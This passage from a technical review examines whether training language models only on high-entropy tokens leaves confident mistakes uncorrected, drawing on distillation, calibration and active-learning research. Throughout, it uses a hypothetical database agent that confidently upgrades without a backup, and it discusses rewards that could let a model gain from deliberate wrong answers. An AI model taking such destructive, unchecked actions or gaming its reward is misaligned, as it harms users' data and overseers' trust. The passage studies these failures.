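If the teacher fully agreed, `upgrade` would score only 0.028. A token at the cutoff of Wang and colleagues' mask, with an entropy of 0.672, scores 0.34 when there is no disagreement. Because the teacher disagrees on `upgrade`, it ranks above that token.

A single extreme divergence can change the ranking, because the method caps the highest entropies before rescaling but not the highest divergences. If one token in the batch had a divergence of 20, `upgrade` would fall to a score of 0.17 and rank below the uncertain token.

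The combined score beat selection by entropy on all three benchmarks for all three mathematics pairs, whether training kept half or a fifth of the tokens. The Qwen3 student's gain on MATH-500 was only 0.5 points when training kept half the tokens, less than the variation Xu and colleagues report, but 3.5 points when it kept a fifth. This is what one would expect if keeping fewer tokens by entropy discards more of the useful confident tokens.

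However, the two methods differ in how they select tokens as well as how they score them. The combined method always takes the highest-scoring tokens, whereas the entropy method draws tokens at random in proportion to their entropy, so some of the gain could come from dropping the random draw. The draw also includes an occasional confident token, so the good result for the most uncertain half doesn't show that a hard mask would do equally well.

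In *Finding the Evidence*, Xiao, Han and colleagues (2026) started with a hard mask that kept only the most uncertain 20% of tokens. They then added confident tokens whose internal representations resembled those of the uncertain ones, favoring those where the teacher disagreed. Across three model pairs, this raised average mathematics scores by 0.8 to 1.5 points over the mask alone. Widening the mask to include up to 60% of tokens made little difference, so the gain probably didn't come from simply using more tokens.

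Most of the benefit came from confident tokens in general, not specifically from disagreements. For one pair, the mask alone averaged 18.8. Adding tokens chosen by disagreement alone raised the average to 19.4, by resemblance alone to 19.7, and by both to 20.1. Xiao and colleagues attribute the smaller gain from disagreement alone to differences in style and to text that had already gone wrong.

### Restoring the update at confident tokens

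Even with a teacher, the softmax still makes updates at confident tokens small. Many systems save computation by comparing the two models only on the token the student wrote. The push on that token's logit is then $(1-p)\ln(q/p)$, where $p$ and $q$ are the student's and teacher's probabilities for it. For `upgrade`, this is $0.01\times(-2.99)\approx-0.03$, even though the two models strongly disagree.

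*Bernoulli On-Policy Distillation* (Cao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect in a 1.7-billion-parameter student. About 72% of the student's tokens had a probability above 0.9, but they supplied only about 2.4% of the total gradient. Training on these tokens alone still improved the student substantially, though less than training on all tokens.

They then replaced the push with $q-p$, the difference in probability. For `upgrade`, that gives $0.05-0.99=-0.94$, about 31 times as strong as the original push. The student's average on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 44.4 to 51.8, and three training runs with different random seeds gave nearly the same gain. The gain remained when the updates were scaled to the overall size of the original ones, so larger steps alone don't explain it. With three other teacher–student pairs, the improvement was only 1.0 to 2.1 points.

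The new formula also limits very large updates at improbable tokens, which could account for part of the gain. A version that removed only the factor $1-p$ scored 49.1 in the main experiment, achieving about two thirds of the improvement. This is good evidence that, with a teacher, the small updates at confident tokens had kept the student from improving more.

Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Token-Level Analysis of Sampled-Token Reverse-KL On-Policy Distillation*, reached a different conclusion about which tokens to favour. Giving more weight to improbable tokens raised a 1.7-billion-parameter student from 66.6 to 69.2 on MATH-500. Reversing the weights to favour confident tokens gave 67.0. But the largest weight was at most double the smallest, and doubling the push on `upgrade` would only take it from −0.03 to −0.06. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about what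 happens when confident tokens get a substantial update.

Even a training signal at every token doesn't guarantee correction. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained students for 200 updates in *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails*. When the teacher was the student model after further reinforcement learning, the measured disagreement between student and teacher fell by 96% on average. With larger teachers, it fell by only 25%, and the gradients weakened while much of the disagreement remained. Zhao and colleagues did not establish why, or how much of the remaining disagreement was at confident tokens.

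### Confident disagreement in right and wrong solutions

In *Beyond the Fork*, Cui (2025) looked for confident disagreements without training on them. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 student attempted problems from the hardest level of MATH500, and an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model served as the teacher. Among more than 300,000 tokens, Cui found a dense cluster where the student's entropy was near zero and its divergence from the teacher was very high. These tokens were markedly denser in wrong solutions than in right ones, though Cui plots the difference without giving a figure.

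This would happen if confident errors caused wrong answers, but it could also have other causes. Harder problems may produce both more disagreement and more failures. Once a solution has gone wrong, there may also be disagreement with the teacher on many later tokens that merely follow from the mistake.

The tokens that Cui ranks as most problematic are mainly formatting. The top two are `lf`, a fragment of a typesetting command, and `\[`, which opens a displayed formula and appeared 1,771 times. "To" and "First", which can commit the student to an approach, rank fourth and sixth. The ranking divides divergence by entropy, so it exaggerates small disagreements at nearly certain tokens. For example, a divergence of 0.1 at an entropy of 0.001 scores 100, while the database agent's dangerous command scores 52.

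### When disagreement does not mean error

Formatting and wording account for much of the disagreement in other models too. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cornerstones or Stumbling Blocks?*, studied tokens on which a student and teacher still disagreed after distillation. These made up about 18% of a typical response and were mostly mathematical delimiters, line breaks, digits and words such as "So" and "Wait". Intervening on these tokens had a negligible effect on reasoning performance. *Bridging Reasoning Trajectories in On-Policy Distillation via Near-Future Guidance* (2026) compared the student's and teacher's continuations after tokens with large disagreement. For about 29% of these tokens, the continuations differed no more than they typically did after tokens with little disagreement.

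In *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) took 40 failed solutions to problems that the teacher could solve, replaced one token with the teacher's choice where the two models preferred different words, and let the student continue. The student succeeded 11.3% of the time, compared with 9.9% when it tried again from the same point without the replacement. Where the student had given the teacher's preferred token a probability below 5%, as the database agent does with `backup`, the gain was 2.1 percentage points instead of 1.4.

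Repeated replacements helped far more. On a separate sample of 200 problems, about 408 replacements per solution raised accuracy from 28.4% to 74.5%, close to the teacher's 76.9%. With only about 25 replacements, accuracy was 18 points higher when they were made at the largest divergences than at randomly chosen disagreements. Disagreement is therefore a useful guide to where a student needs help, even though most individual disagreements don't decide the answer. The teacher can also be wrong. On a few problems that the student sometimes solved and the teacher did not, the replacements lowered accuracy from 31% to 19%, although this group had only 16 solutions.

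Even the examples Xu and colleagues chose to illustrate confident errors are ambiguous. In one, the student adds 16, 72, 72, 36 and 4 and writes 190, giving the final zero a probability of 91%. The teacher ranks a 6 higher, which would make the total 196. The right answer is 200, so the mistake came earlier and the teacher's correction is also wrong. In another, the student repeats the variable $k$ with 99.8% confidence, while the teacher gives a higher probability to substituting the number 2. The teacher still gives $k$ 30%, which suggests a difference in approach more than an error.

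A teacher can also miss mistakes, because it scores each token given everything the student has already written. In Thinking Machines Lab's example, a question asks how many ice cubes remain in a hot frying pan, and the student treats it as arithmetic. The teacher penalized the beginnings of the phrases that led the student astray but not the wrong final answer, which was predictable from the preceding text. *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026) trained a student only on problems it failed and found that both its disagreement with the teacher and its accuracy on other problems fell. Once the database agent has upgraded without a backup, a teacher might similarly penalize none of the later commands.

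### What carries over to reinforcement learning with a checker

These experiments show that some of the tokens a high-entropy mask discards contain correctable mistakes, but not that RLVR would correct them without the mask. A teacher's feedback targets `upgrade` specifically, whereas GRPO would also penalize every sound, confident token in the failed rollout.

The best distillation result for high-entropy selection also can't establish whether the mask is harmless in RLVR, even though Wang and colleagues' top-20% mask did well in RLVR. A more direct test would use a teacher only to find tokens where the student is confident but the teacher disagrees, then train the student with a checker's rewards. One run would use the ordinary mask, a second would add those tokens, and a third would instead add the same number of confident tokens on which the teacher and student agree. If the second run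 corrected more errors than the third, the teacher's disagreement would have identified tokens that RLVR could use.

A teacher would also miss some confident mistakes. If the teacher, like the student, had learned to upgrade without a backup, the divergence between them would be near zero. The experiments with a teacher measured success in mathematics, programming, instruction following and planning, not whether the student's actions were harmful. Developers of the strongest models have no stronger teacher, so they need known answers or other outside checks to find where their models are confidently wrong.

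## How often language models are confidently wrong

A mask that skips confident tokens does little harm if models are rarely wrong when they are confident. Researchers usually study this through calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Their measurements show that confident errors are common, but no calibration score counts them directly.

### Calibration error

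The standard score is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, researchers sort $N$ answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin $B_m$, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\operatorname{acc}(B_m)-\operatorname{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 decisions of many kinds, at two levels of confidence.

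| Confidence | Decisions | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 8,000 | 7,840 | 160 |
| 60% | 2,000 | 1,200 | 800 |

Accuracy equals confidence in both rows, so the ECE is zero. Yet the agent made 160 of its 960 errors, or one in six, with 98% confidence. Those 160 errors could all be the same mistake. The ECE would still be zero if the agent skipped the backup all 160 times it faced that decision and got its other 7,840 confident decisions right.

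A second score, the AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. It is 0.85 in this example, compared with 0.5 for confidence assigned at random. A model can do well on one score and badly on the other. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* that a model that gives every answer the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy, has an ECE of zero, but its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

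### Confident errors on questions a model can answer

In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) looked for cases where a model gives a wrong answer with high certainty although it can produce the right one. They tested open models from Mistral, Meta and Google, mostly with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on trivia questions from the public datasets TriviaQA and Natural Questions.

They first asked each question six times, once taking the most probable token at each step and five times sampling at a temperature of 0.5. If all six answers matched the reference, they counted the model as knowing the answer. The base models, which had only been pretrained, passed this test on about two thirds of TriviaQA and a third of Natural Questions.

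Then they asked the known questions again with different text in front, such as an ordinary user's request for help. With these realistic prompts, the base models got between 4% and 11% of the questions wrong. Even an instruction to be "truthful and meticulously accurate" could cause an error. With that instruction, Llama-3.1-8B changed its answer for Greenland's national animal from polar bear to "Arctic fox".

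To check whether the six-answer test measured knowledge, the researchers shifted the models' internal activations towards the pattern typical of right answers by adding a vector to them. This corrected 13–21% of the errors on known questions, but only 5–7% of the errors on questions the model had failed all six times. The difference is evidence that the test measures knowledge, although most errors in both groups remained.

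Simhi and colleagues measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between the two most probable first tokens, and semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely they are spread across the groups. Between 9% and 43% of the errors on known questions came with high certainty, depending on the model, dataset and measure. For the Mistral base model on Natural Questions, the figure was 40% by first-token probability and 20% by semantic entropy.

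These percentages are shares of errors, not of all answers. With realistic prompts, Mistral gave wrong answers to about 9% of the Natural Questions items it knew, so its high-certainty errors, measured by first-token probability, were roughly 4% of those items. On TriviaQA, they were about 1%. Both figures exclude confident wrong answers to questions the model never got right, and there were many more of those questions.

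High-certainty errors were also more likely than other errors to recur under a different prompt. For Llama on Natural Questions, the sets of high-certainty errors under two kinds of prompt overlapped by 26%, compared with 5% for random sets of errors of the same size. The most certain of these errors would be hard for GRPO to correct, because a model that almost always answers correctly with one wording and incorrectly with another mostly produces zero-variance groups with both.

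The study was designed to provoke the errors, and the answers were at most five tokens long. The rates may be quite different in long derivations or when an agent chooses its next command.

### What counts as confident

The figure of 9–43% depends heavily on the threshold Simhi and colleagues chose for counting an answer as certain. They set it to minimize the number of wrong answers above it plus the number of right answers below it, using equal numbers of right and wrong answers to make the test stricter. With the natural proportions, right answers would dominate the count, and the best threshold would be lower to avoid classing many of them as uncertain. More errors would then count as certain.

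Even so, the threshold for high certainty could be low. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, it was a first-token probability of 0.5 for the Mistral base model on TriviaQA, and about 20% of the model's errors exceeded it. If the most likely token has a probability of only 0.5, the position is uncertain enough for a mask with a threshold of 0.672 to keep, so some of these high-certainty errors are outside the mask's blind spot.

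Better evidence comes from the version of Mistral that its developers trained further to follow instructions. In about 20% of its errors, the first token had a probability of at least 0.9. The mask would exclude such a token unless the remaining probability was spread over many alternatives. Gemma models with 9 and 27 billion parameters made errors with similar certainty, so larger size alone didn't remove the problem.

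### Three measures of confidence

Besides using token probabilities, researchers measure a model's confidence by checking how often its answers agree in meaning, or by asking the model to state it. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 responses to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer, even though they begin with different tokens.

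A high-entropy mask is closest to the token-probability measure, because both are calculated one position at a time and count different wordings as different choices. Suppose a model often answers "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia, which is Canberra.

| How the model answers | Entropy at the first token | Entropy where it names the city | Responses naming Sydney |
|---|---|---|---|
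| In its own words | 1.08 | 0.06 | Nearly all |
| In one word | 0.06 | 0.06 | Nearly all |
| After reasoning that can go either way | Varies | 0.06 | Half |

In the first row, the model begins with "Sydney" 40% of the time, "It" 35% and "The" 25%, so its first token is uncertain even though its answer is confident. The mask keeps that token, but updating it can only change how the model phrases the mistake. In the second row, the model begins with "Sydney" 99% of the time, so both the token and the answer are confident, and the mask excludes the token.

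In the third row, the model decides between Sydney and Canberra while reasoning, then names the chosen city with 99% probability. The last token therefore looks confident even though the model was unsure of the answer. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) reports this effect in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. The average probability of the answer tokens had an ECE of 0.36, which the paper attributes to the model having already chosen an answer in its reasoning. A mask does the least harm in this case, because the uncertain tokens in the reasoning determine the answer and the rewards differ between rollouts.

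Agreement between responses is a good guide to how often all the rollouts for a prompt will earn the same reward, and token entropy determines which updates a mask removes. A model's stated confidence determines neither, and it hardly varies. Wang, Luo and colleagues sampled ten responses per mathematics question from three models from different families. Fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 50%, and high values were just as common among wrong answers, so nearly every error is confident by this measure.

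The choice of measure also affects how well calibrated a model looks. In more than 650 evaluations of models with up to 72 billion parameters, Nakkiran and colleagues measured confidence by how often a model's responses agreed. They found that base models were nearly always well calibrated when they answered directly. When base models reasoned step by step on school mathematics, they were poorly calibrated because they were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but many individual responses gave a different one. A model can therefore have a high ECE while making few confident errors.

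### What reinforcement learning does to calibration

Early studies looked at reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward comes from a model trained on people's preferences. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) found that Anthropic's large pretrained models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. After RLHF, the models looked poorly calibrated, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) also found that calibration was good before reinforcement learning and worse after it. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that RLHF generally worsened the calibration of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's token probabilities.

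Raising the temperature doesn't change which answer is most likely. At a temperature of 2.5, the database agent would still assign `upgrade` a probability of 86%. The entropy would be only 0.40, so the mask would still exclude this decision from the update.

More recent studies measured calibration before and after RLVR. Damani and colleagues tested their HotpotQA model on HotpotQA and six other datasets. Ma, Wen and colleagues (*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, 2026) and Wang, Luo and colleagues each trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics.

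| Study | Test questions | Measure of confidence | ECE before | ECE after RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | HotpotQA, as in training | Stated | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| Damani and colleagues | Six other datasets | Stated | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Ma and colleagues | Mathematics, as in training | Token probability | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Ma and colleagues | Mathematics, as in training | Stated | 0.44 | 0.37 |
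| Wang, Luo and colleagues | Mathematics, as in training | Stated | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| Wang, Luo and colleagues | Eight other datasets | Stated | 0.47 | 0.52 |

ECE fell on the subject the models trained on and rose on other subjects. ECE also falls when confidence stays high and more answers are right, so the drop doesn't show that the models became more cautious. On HotpotQA, training raised accuracy from 40% to 63%, which cut the error rate from 60% to 37%. The ECE and the Brier score (the average squared gap between confidence and correctness) were both 0.37 after training, as expected if the model stated about 100% confidence in every answer. Nearly all of its remaining errors were therefore confident.

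On the six other datasets, accuracy barely changed, from 53.3% to 53.9%, while ECE rose. Training had made the model more confident without making it noticeably more accurate, which is the more worrying pattern for blind spots.

Reinforcement learning has a mixed effect on AUROC. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) found that AUROC fell during GRPO as accuracy improved. Ma and colleagues measured a drop from 0.80 to 0.75 with token probabilities and from 0.61 to 0.53 with stated confidence. Wang, Luo and colleagues found that it rose slightly on mathematics and fell slightly elsewhere.

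Ma and colleagues also report that average confidence on problems from AIME 2024 rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 during GRPO. Their overconfidence score, which covers only bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362 when they measured confidence by token probabilities, but fell when they used the confidence the model stated. Under the published formula, this score cannot exceed the expected calibration error, yet the score reported after training is well above it. The researchers probably averaged over only the overconfident answers. If so, the rise means those answers became more overconfident, not that there were more of them.

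They explain the trend by arguing that the reward for correctness is highest when the model puts all its probability on a single right response. This is overstated, since spreading probability over several right responses earns just as much. But the reward doesn't preserve that spread, and it doesn't penalize confident wrong answers more than uncertain ones.

None of these measurements shows how a high-entropy mask affects confident errors. They compare a model's answers before and after training without such a mask, and don't trace wrong answers to particular tokens.

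### Why training and grading favour confident guesses

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that pretraining normally produces some errors, even when the training text is error-free. Pretraining encourages calibration, because if a model gave too much probability to some group of statements, lowering that probability would improve its predictions. But a calibrated model can still get facts wrong when they follow no pattern, as with birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong.

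Later training could teach the model to admit that it doesn't know, but most tests discourage this. If a right answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade this way, while the tenth gives only partial credit for expressing uncertainty. Damani and colleagues make the same criticism of RLVR, which usually gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else.

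Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target $t$ in each question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. If the chance of being right is $p$, the expected score for answering is

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only if $p$ exceeds $t$. With a target of 90%, a mistake costs 9 points, and answering with an 80% chance of being right loses 1 point on average.

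A language model can word a guess confidently even when it is uncertain which tokens to produce. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. The day and month tokens were probably uncertain enough for a high-entropy mask to keep them in the update, but the decision to give a date at all may have been nearly certain. The usual reward gives 0 to both a wrong date and "I don't know", so it doesn't favor abstaining over a wrong guess. A penalty for wrong answers would, but the mask could then remove the update at the token where the model commits to giving a date.

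### Rewards for calibrated confidence

Another approach is to have the model state its confidence $q$ and to reward it for being accurate about that too. Damani and colleagues use the reward

$$R=z-(q-z)^2$$

where $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer stated with 95% confidence earns −0.90, and one stated with 10% confidence earns −0.01. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

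$$p-\big[p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2\big]=p^2-(q-p)^2$$

The expected score is highest when the stated confidence $q$ equals the probability $p$ that the answer is right. It then equals $p^2$, which is larger for answers that are more likely to be right. The model therefore can't gain by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating zero confidence in it. A logarithmic penalty doesn't have this property. Under that penalty, a deliberate mistake stated with zero confidence earns 0, while an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right earns $0.5-0.69=-0.19$ on average.

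On HotpotQA, this reward reduced ECE from 0.37 with ordinary RLVR to 0.03, while accuracy barely changed, from 63.0% to 62.1%. On the six other datasets, ECE fell from 0.46 to 0.21, which is still a substantial error.

Ma and colleagues found a larger drop in accuracy on AIME 2024, where the same reward gave 32.8%, compared with 40.0% for GRPO. They argue that when a model is overconfident, the update that improves accuracy conflicts with the one that improves calibration. Their method applies a correctness reward only to the reasoning and answer tokens, and a calibration reward only to the tokens that state the confidence. It reached 41.6% accuracy and reduced ECE from 0.52 to 0.19. The test has only 30 problems, so the accuracy differences are uncertain.

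These rewards, like any attempt to correct a confident error, work slowly when the model nearly always makes the same choice. Wang, Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with the reward from Damani and colleagues and found that the model kept choosing from a few high confidence values. They prove that the average updates are tiny when one value has nearly all the probability, so a model that nearly always writes "95%" learns very slowly to write "40%". Entropy at the tokens stating the confidence also stayed low throughout training, so a high-entropy mask would probably exclude many of them and remove even these small updates.

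Their solution is a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 responses to each question and replace the confidence stated in each with the average of the question's success rate and that response's correctness. If the model solves a question 40% of the time, a correct response gets a target of 70% and a wrong one gets 20%. Training then uses equal numbers of examples for each target value, so the model learns to write low values as well as high ones. Adding this stage reduced ECE after reinforcement learning from 0.14 to 0.09 on mathematics and from 0.31 to 0.18 on other subjects.

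Better calibration does not by itself make answers more accurate. The supervised stage alone reduced ECE on mathematics from 0.34 to 0.14, while accuracy fell from 59.3% to 58.5%. Similarly, the database agent could learn to state only 20% confidence that it had followed its instructions and still skip the backup. The number would help only if other software or a person used it to stop the upgrade.

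## Evidence from classifiers that ask for labels only when unsure

Researchers have chosen training data by uncertainty since at least 1994, mainly to save on labelling. A company may have millions of documents but only enough money to label a few hundred. In active learning, the training program chooses which documents people should label, usually those the current classifier is least sure about. This rule, called uncertainty sampling, misses confident mistakes as a high-entropy mask does, so its failures provide the longest record of this blind spot.

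### How uncertainty sampling works

Dasgupta's *Two faces of active learning* describes the standard procedure. People label a few random cases, and the program fits a classifier to them. The program then requests a label for the case closest to the decision boundary, where the prediction switches from one class to the other. It refits the classifier and requests another label in the same way until the labeling budget runs out. Some versions measure uncertainty by entropy or by the gap between the two most probable classes.

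Asking for labels only when unsure can greatly reduce the number of labels a classifier needs. Suppose every case is a point on a line, with negative cases to the left of some threshold and positive cases to the right. Each well-chosen label halves the interval that could contain the threshold. If it takes a million random labels to reach a given accuracy, it takes only about 20 labels chosen this way.

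### A group that never gets a label

The method can fail when the data are less tidy. *Hierarchical Sampling for Active Learning* (Dasgupta and Hsu, 2008) gives an example with four groups of cases on a line, here called A to D from left to right. The classifier can only choose a threshold and classify every case to the right of it as positive.

| Group | Share of cases | True label | Threshold in the middle of C | Threshold between A and B |
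|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | Negative | All right | All right |
| B | 5% | Positive | All wrong | All right |
| C | 5% | Left half negative, right half positive | All right | Left half wrong |
| D | 45% | Positive | All right | All right |
| Total error | | | 5% | 2.5% |

If the program starts with ten random labels, there is a 35% chance ($0.9^{10}$) that they all come from A and D. The first threshold then falls near the centre of the line, inside C, and so does the most uncertain case. Each new label refines the threshold within C, so the next label requested is also from C. The classifier confidently calls all of B negative and never gets a label that would correct it. Even with infinitely many labels, it ends up with twice the lowest possible error.

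That conclusion assumes an endless supply of cases near the threshold. In a pool of 10,000 cases, group C would contain 500, and the program would request labels for all of them before moving to any other group.

Dasgupta and Hsu call the cause sampling bias, because the labelled cases look less and less like the data as a whole. They propose grouping similar cases, labelling random members of each group, and moving on only when those labels show that nearly the whole group belongs to one class. B would then get some labels no matter how confident the classifier was.

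Dasgupta describes another remedy, which is to consider every classifier that fits the labels so far and request a label wherever those classifiers disagree. After ten labels from A and D, any threshold between them fits equally well. These thresholds disagree about B, so the method requests labels from B. The original method overlooks B because it relies on the confidence of a single classifier, just as a high-entropy mask relies on the entropy of a single model.

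### Missed clusters in news articles

Schütze, Velipasaoglu and Pedersen (2006) studied this failure, which they call the missed cluster effect, in text classification. A category such as "war" may contain several kinds of article, and the classifier may never request a label for some of them. In a collection of Reuters news stories, about a third of the relevant documents were in missed clusters after 100 rounds of active learning. Schütze and colleagues also found evidence that no general and efficient method can remove the bias or reliably show which classes a classifier has learned.

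A year later, the same researchers tried a partial remedy in *Improving Active Learning Recall via Disjunctive Boolean Constraints* (Velipasaoglu, Schütze and Pedersen, 2007). They trained classifiers for 43 Reuters categories, starting each with five relevant and five irrelevant documents. For one category, a classifier trained on all the labels found 77% of the relevant documents. A classifier trained with 200 rounds of uncertainty sampling found only 54%, although 83% of the documents it selected were relevant.

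They then restricted the requests to documents containing at least one of ten terms that were unusually common in the labelled set. For this category, relevant documents were about 15 times as common in the restricted set as in the whole pool, and the classifier had wrongly rejected most of them. The share of relevant documents it found rose from 54% to about 69%. Across all categories, the average relative gain was only 5.1%, and the smallest categories did not improve.

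Uncertainty sampling works even less well when the starting labels lack a whole class. In *Active Data Discovery*, Kothawade, Ghosh and colleagues (2022) first select images that differ from the labelled ones, then look for more images similar to any new class they find. This raised accuracy on the missing classes by about 10–15% over the best existing method they tested.

### Labelling single tokens or whole sentences

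The closest parallel to a token mask is an experiment on finding names and technical terms in text. *On Proper Unit Selection in Active Learning* (Tomanek, Laws and colleagues, 2009) compared two ways of requesting labels. One requested them for individual uncertain tokens, and the other for every token in sentences with high average uncertainty, including tokens the classifier was sure about.

In one test, the researchers combined biomedical sentences that mentioned cancers with news sentences that mentioned people. No sentence contained both, and tokens naming cancers were 9.4 times as common as those naming people. Training began with 20 sentences that mentioned neither. The classifier then confidently failed to recognize people for more than 4,000 labelled tokens with token selection and almost 30,000 with sentence selection. It recovered only after it had, with low confidence, mistaken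 a few people for cancers, which led the program to request their labels.

The result was different in ordinary biomedical text, where 26% of the sentences that mentioned a gene or protein also mentioned a genetic variation, the rarer class. Sentence selection largely avoided the problem, because requesting labels for a sentence with an uncertain gene name often provided labels for genetic variations too. Token selection still learned the rarer class late when the starting sentences lacked it. The comparison is imperfect, because the two methods used different kinds of classifier, and token selection needed fewer labelled tokens overall.

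Ordinary GRPO resembles sentence selection because it applies a rollout's advantage to confident tokens as well as uncertain ones. A high-entropy mask is more like token selection. This evidence suggests that confident tokens can reveal a blind spot, even when including them looks like wasted effort.

### Paying people to find confident mistakes

If a classifier's uncertainty can't locate its confident mistakes, they have to be found another way. *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) turned the search into a paid game. It calls confident mistakes "unknown unknowns" and low-confidence mistakes "known unknowns".

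The classifiers identified hate speech and adult content so that advertisers could avoid it. Random checks are a poor way to find the mistakes that matter. If one web page in 1,000 contains hate speech and the classifier misses 5% of those pages, a reviewer has to check an average of 20,000 random pages to find one miss.

The researchers instead asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to submit pages that would fool the classifier. Workers earned a cent for the basic task and up to 50 cents for each page that fooled it, with higher payments when the classifier was more confident in its error. Other people verified the submissions. In an early version, most workers submitted harmless pages that the classifier had flagged, because those were easier to find. The researchers then created a separate task for offensive pages that the classifier had labeled harmless.

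For comparison, student reviewers checked pages drawn equally from each range of classifier confidence, a standard method that deliberately includes many uncertain cases. They found errors in 9% of pages for hate speech and 16% for adult content. Among the workers' submissions, the error rates were 27% for hate speech and more than 25% for adult content. In a quarter of the errors that workers found, the classifier was 100% confident that the page was harmless. Most of the errors that students found were close to the decision boundary.

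The errors the workers found also had patterns in common. A new classifier trained on some of them did well on the rest, but poorly on the errors from the standard method. This suggests that the original classifier was confidently wrong across whole regions, not just on scattered exceptions. We can't tell from the study how common such errors were on the web, because the workers were searching for them. Attenberg and colleagues also did not test whether retraining on these errors would correct the classifier.

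In *Contradict the Machine*, Vandenhof and Law (2019) give workers more guidance by showing them simple rules that approximate the model's confident predictions. The workers then try to find cases that contradict these rules.

### Searching for confident mistakes automatically

In *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016) automated the choice of cases to check. Their method needs an oracle (a person or other source that can supply the true label) and searches only predictions made with more than 65% confidence. A 65:35 choice has an entropy of 0.647, so for two-way choices the search covers almost exactly the cases that a mask with an entropy threshold of 0.672 would exclude.

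The method first divides these cases into groups with similar features and similar confidence. It checks one case from each group, and after that it always draws the next case from the group $i$ with the highest value of

$$\bar u_i+b_i$$

Here $\bar u_i$ is the average reward from the group so far, with recent checks weighted more heavily. Finding a confident error earns a reward of 1, minus a penalty for checking. The bonus $b_i$ is larger for groups with few checks, so the search keeps returning to them.

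In one of four tests, the researchers trained a classifier on photographs of black dogs and of cats that were not black. It learned to tell them apart by colour and confidently labelled white dogs as cats. A search that could check 20% of the confident predictions soon concentrated on groups of white and brown dogs and mostly left white cats alone. It did better than checking random cases, the cases with the lowest confidence above 65%, or the cases least like the training data.

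The method assumes that confident errors cluster together and that the available features can distinguish them. It can also use up its label requests on similar errors. *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns* (Bansal and Weld, 2018) found that the first errors this kind of search turned up were mostly images of tabby cats near a cage. The paper proposed rewarding a search for finding errors that resemble many of the classifier's other confident predictions, which favours variety. By that measure, the paper's search beat the earlier one by 24–46%, but achieved only 48–74% of the score of a search given the location of every error.

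### Errors that the stated confidence already predicts

Maurer and Bennette (2018), in *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, object that many of these discoveries are unsurprising. If a classifier is 65% confident, it should be wrong 35% of the time, so finding such errors may only confirm that it works as intended. A search should instead look for places where errors are more common than the confidence implies. Their standardized discovery ratio compares the two:

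$$\text{SDR}=\frac{\text{errors found}}{\sum_x(1-c_x)}$$

where $c_x$ is the confidence in each checked case. A ratio of 1 means that the classifier made as many errors as expected.

The ratio of actual errors to predicted errors depends heavily on which decisions are checked. In the earlier calibration example, an agent made 8,000 decisions with 98% confidence and got 160 wrong. Checking all 8,000 would give a ratio of 1. If all 160 errors were skipped backups, checking only those 160 decisions would find 160 errors where the stated confidence predicted 3.2, a ratio of 50.

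Maurer and Bennette designed a search that gives more credit for errors at higher confidence and favours cases spread across the data. On photographs of cats and dogs, its median ratio was 1.2 times that of Bansal and Weld's search and 1.6 times that of the search by Lakkaraju and colleagues. On two sets of sentences about films, where overconfidence was greatest just above the 65% cutoff, the methods performed about equally. Maurer and Bennette found that checking the least confident cases above the cutoff beat Bansal and Weld's search on Bansal and Weld's own measure, contrary to the original result. The ranking of these methods is therefore less certain than the existence of the errors.

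The objection supports using a mask where a model's confidence is accurate, because there is little overconfidence to correct. But even a rare, expected mistake can be worth preventing if it destroys a database. A token's probability also isn't an estimate of how likely the token is to be right. If upgrading without a backup is always wrong, 100 checks of the database agent's `upgrade` command would find 100 errors. Treating the command's 99% probability as confidence that it is right would predict only one.

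### How far the comparison holds

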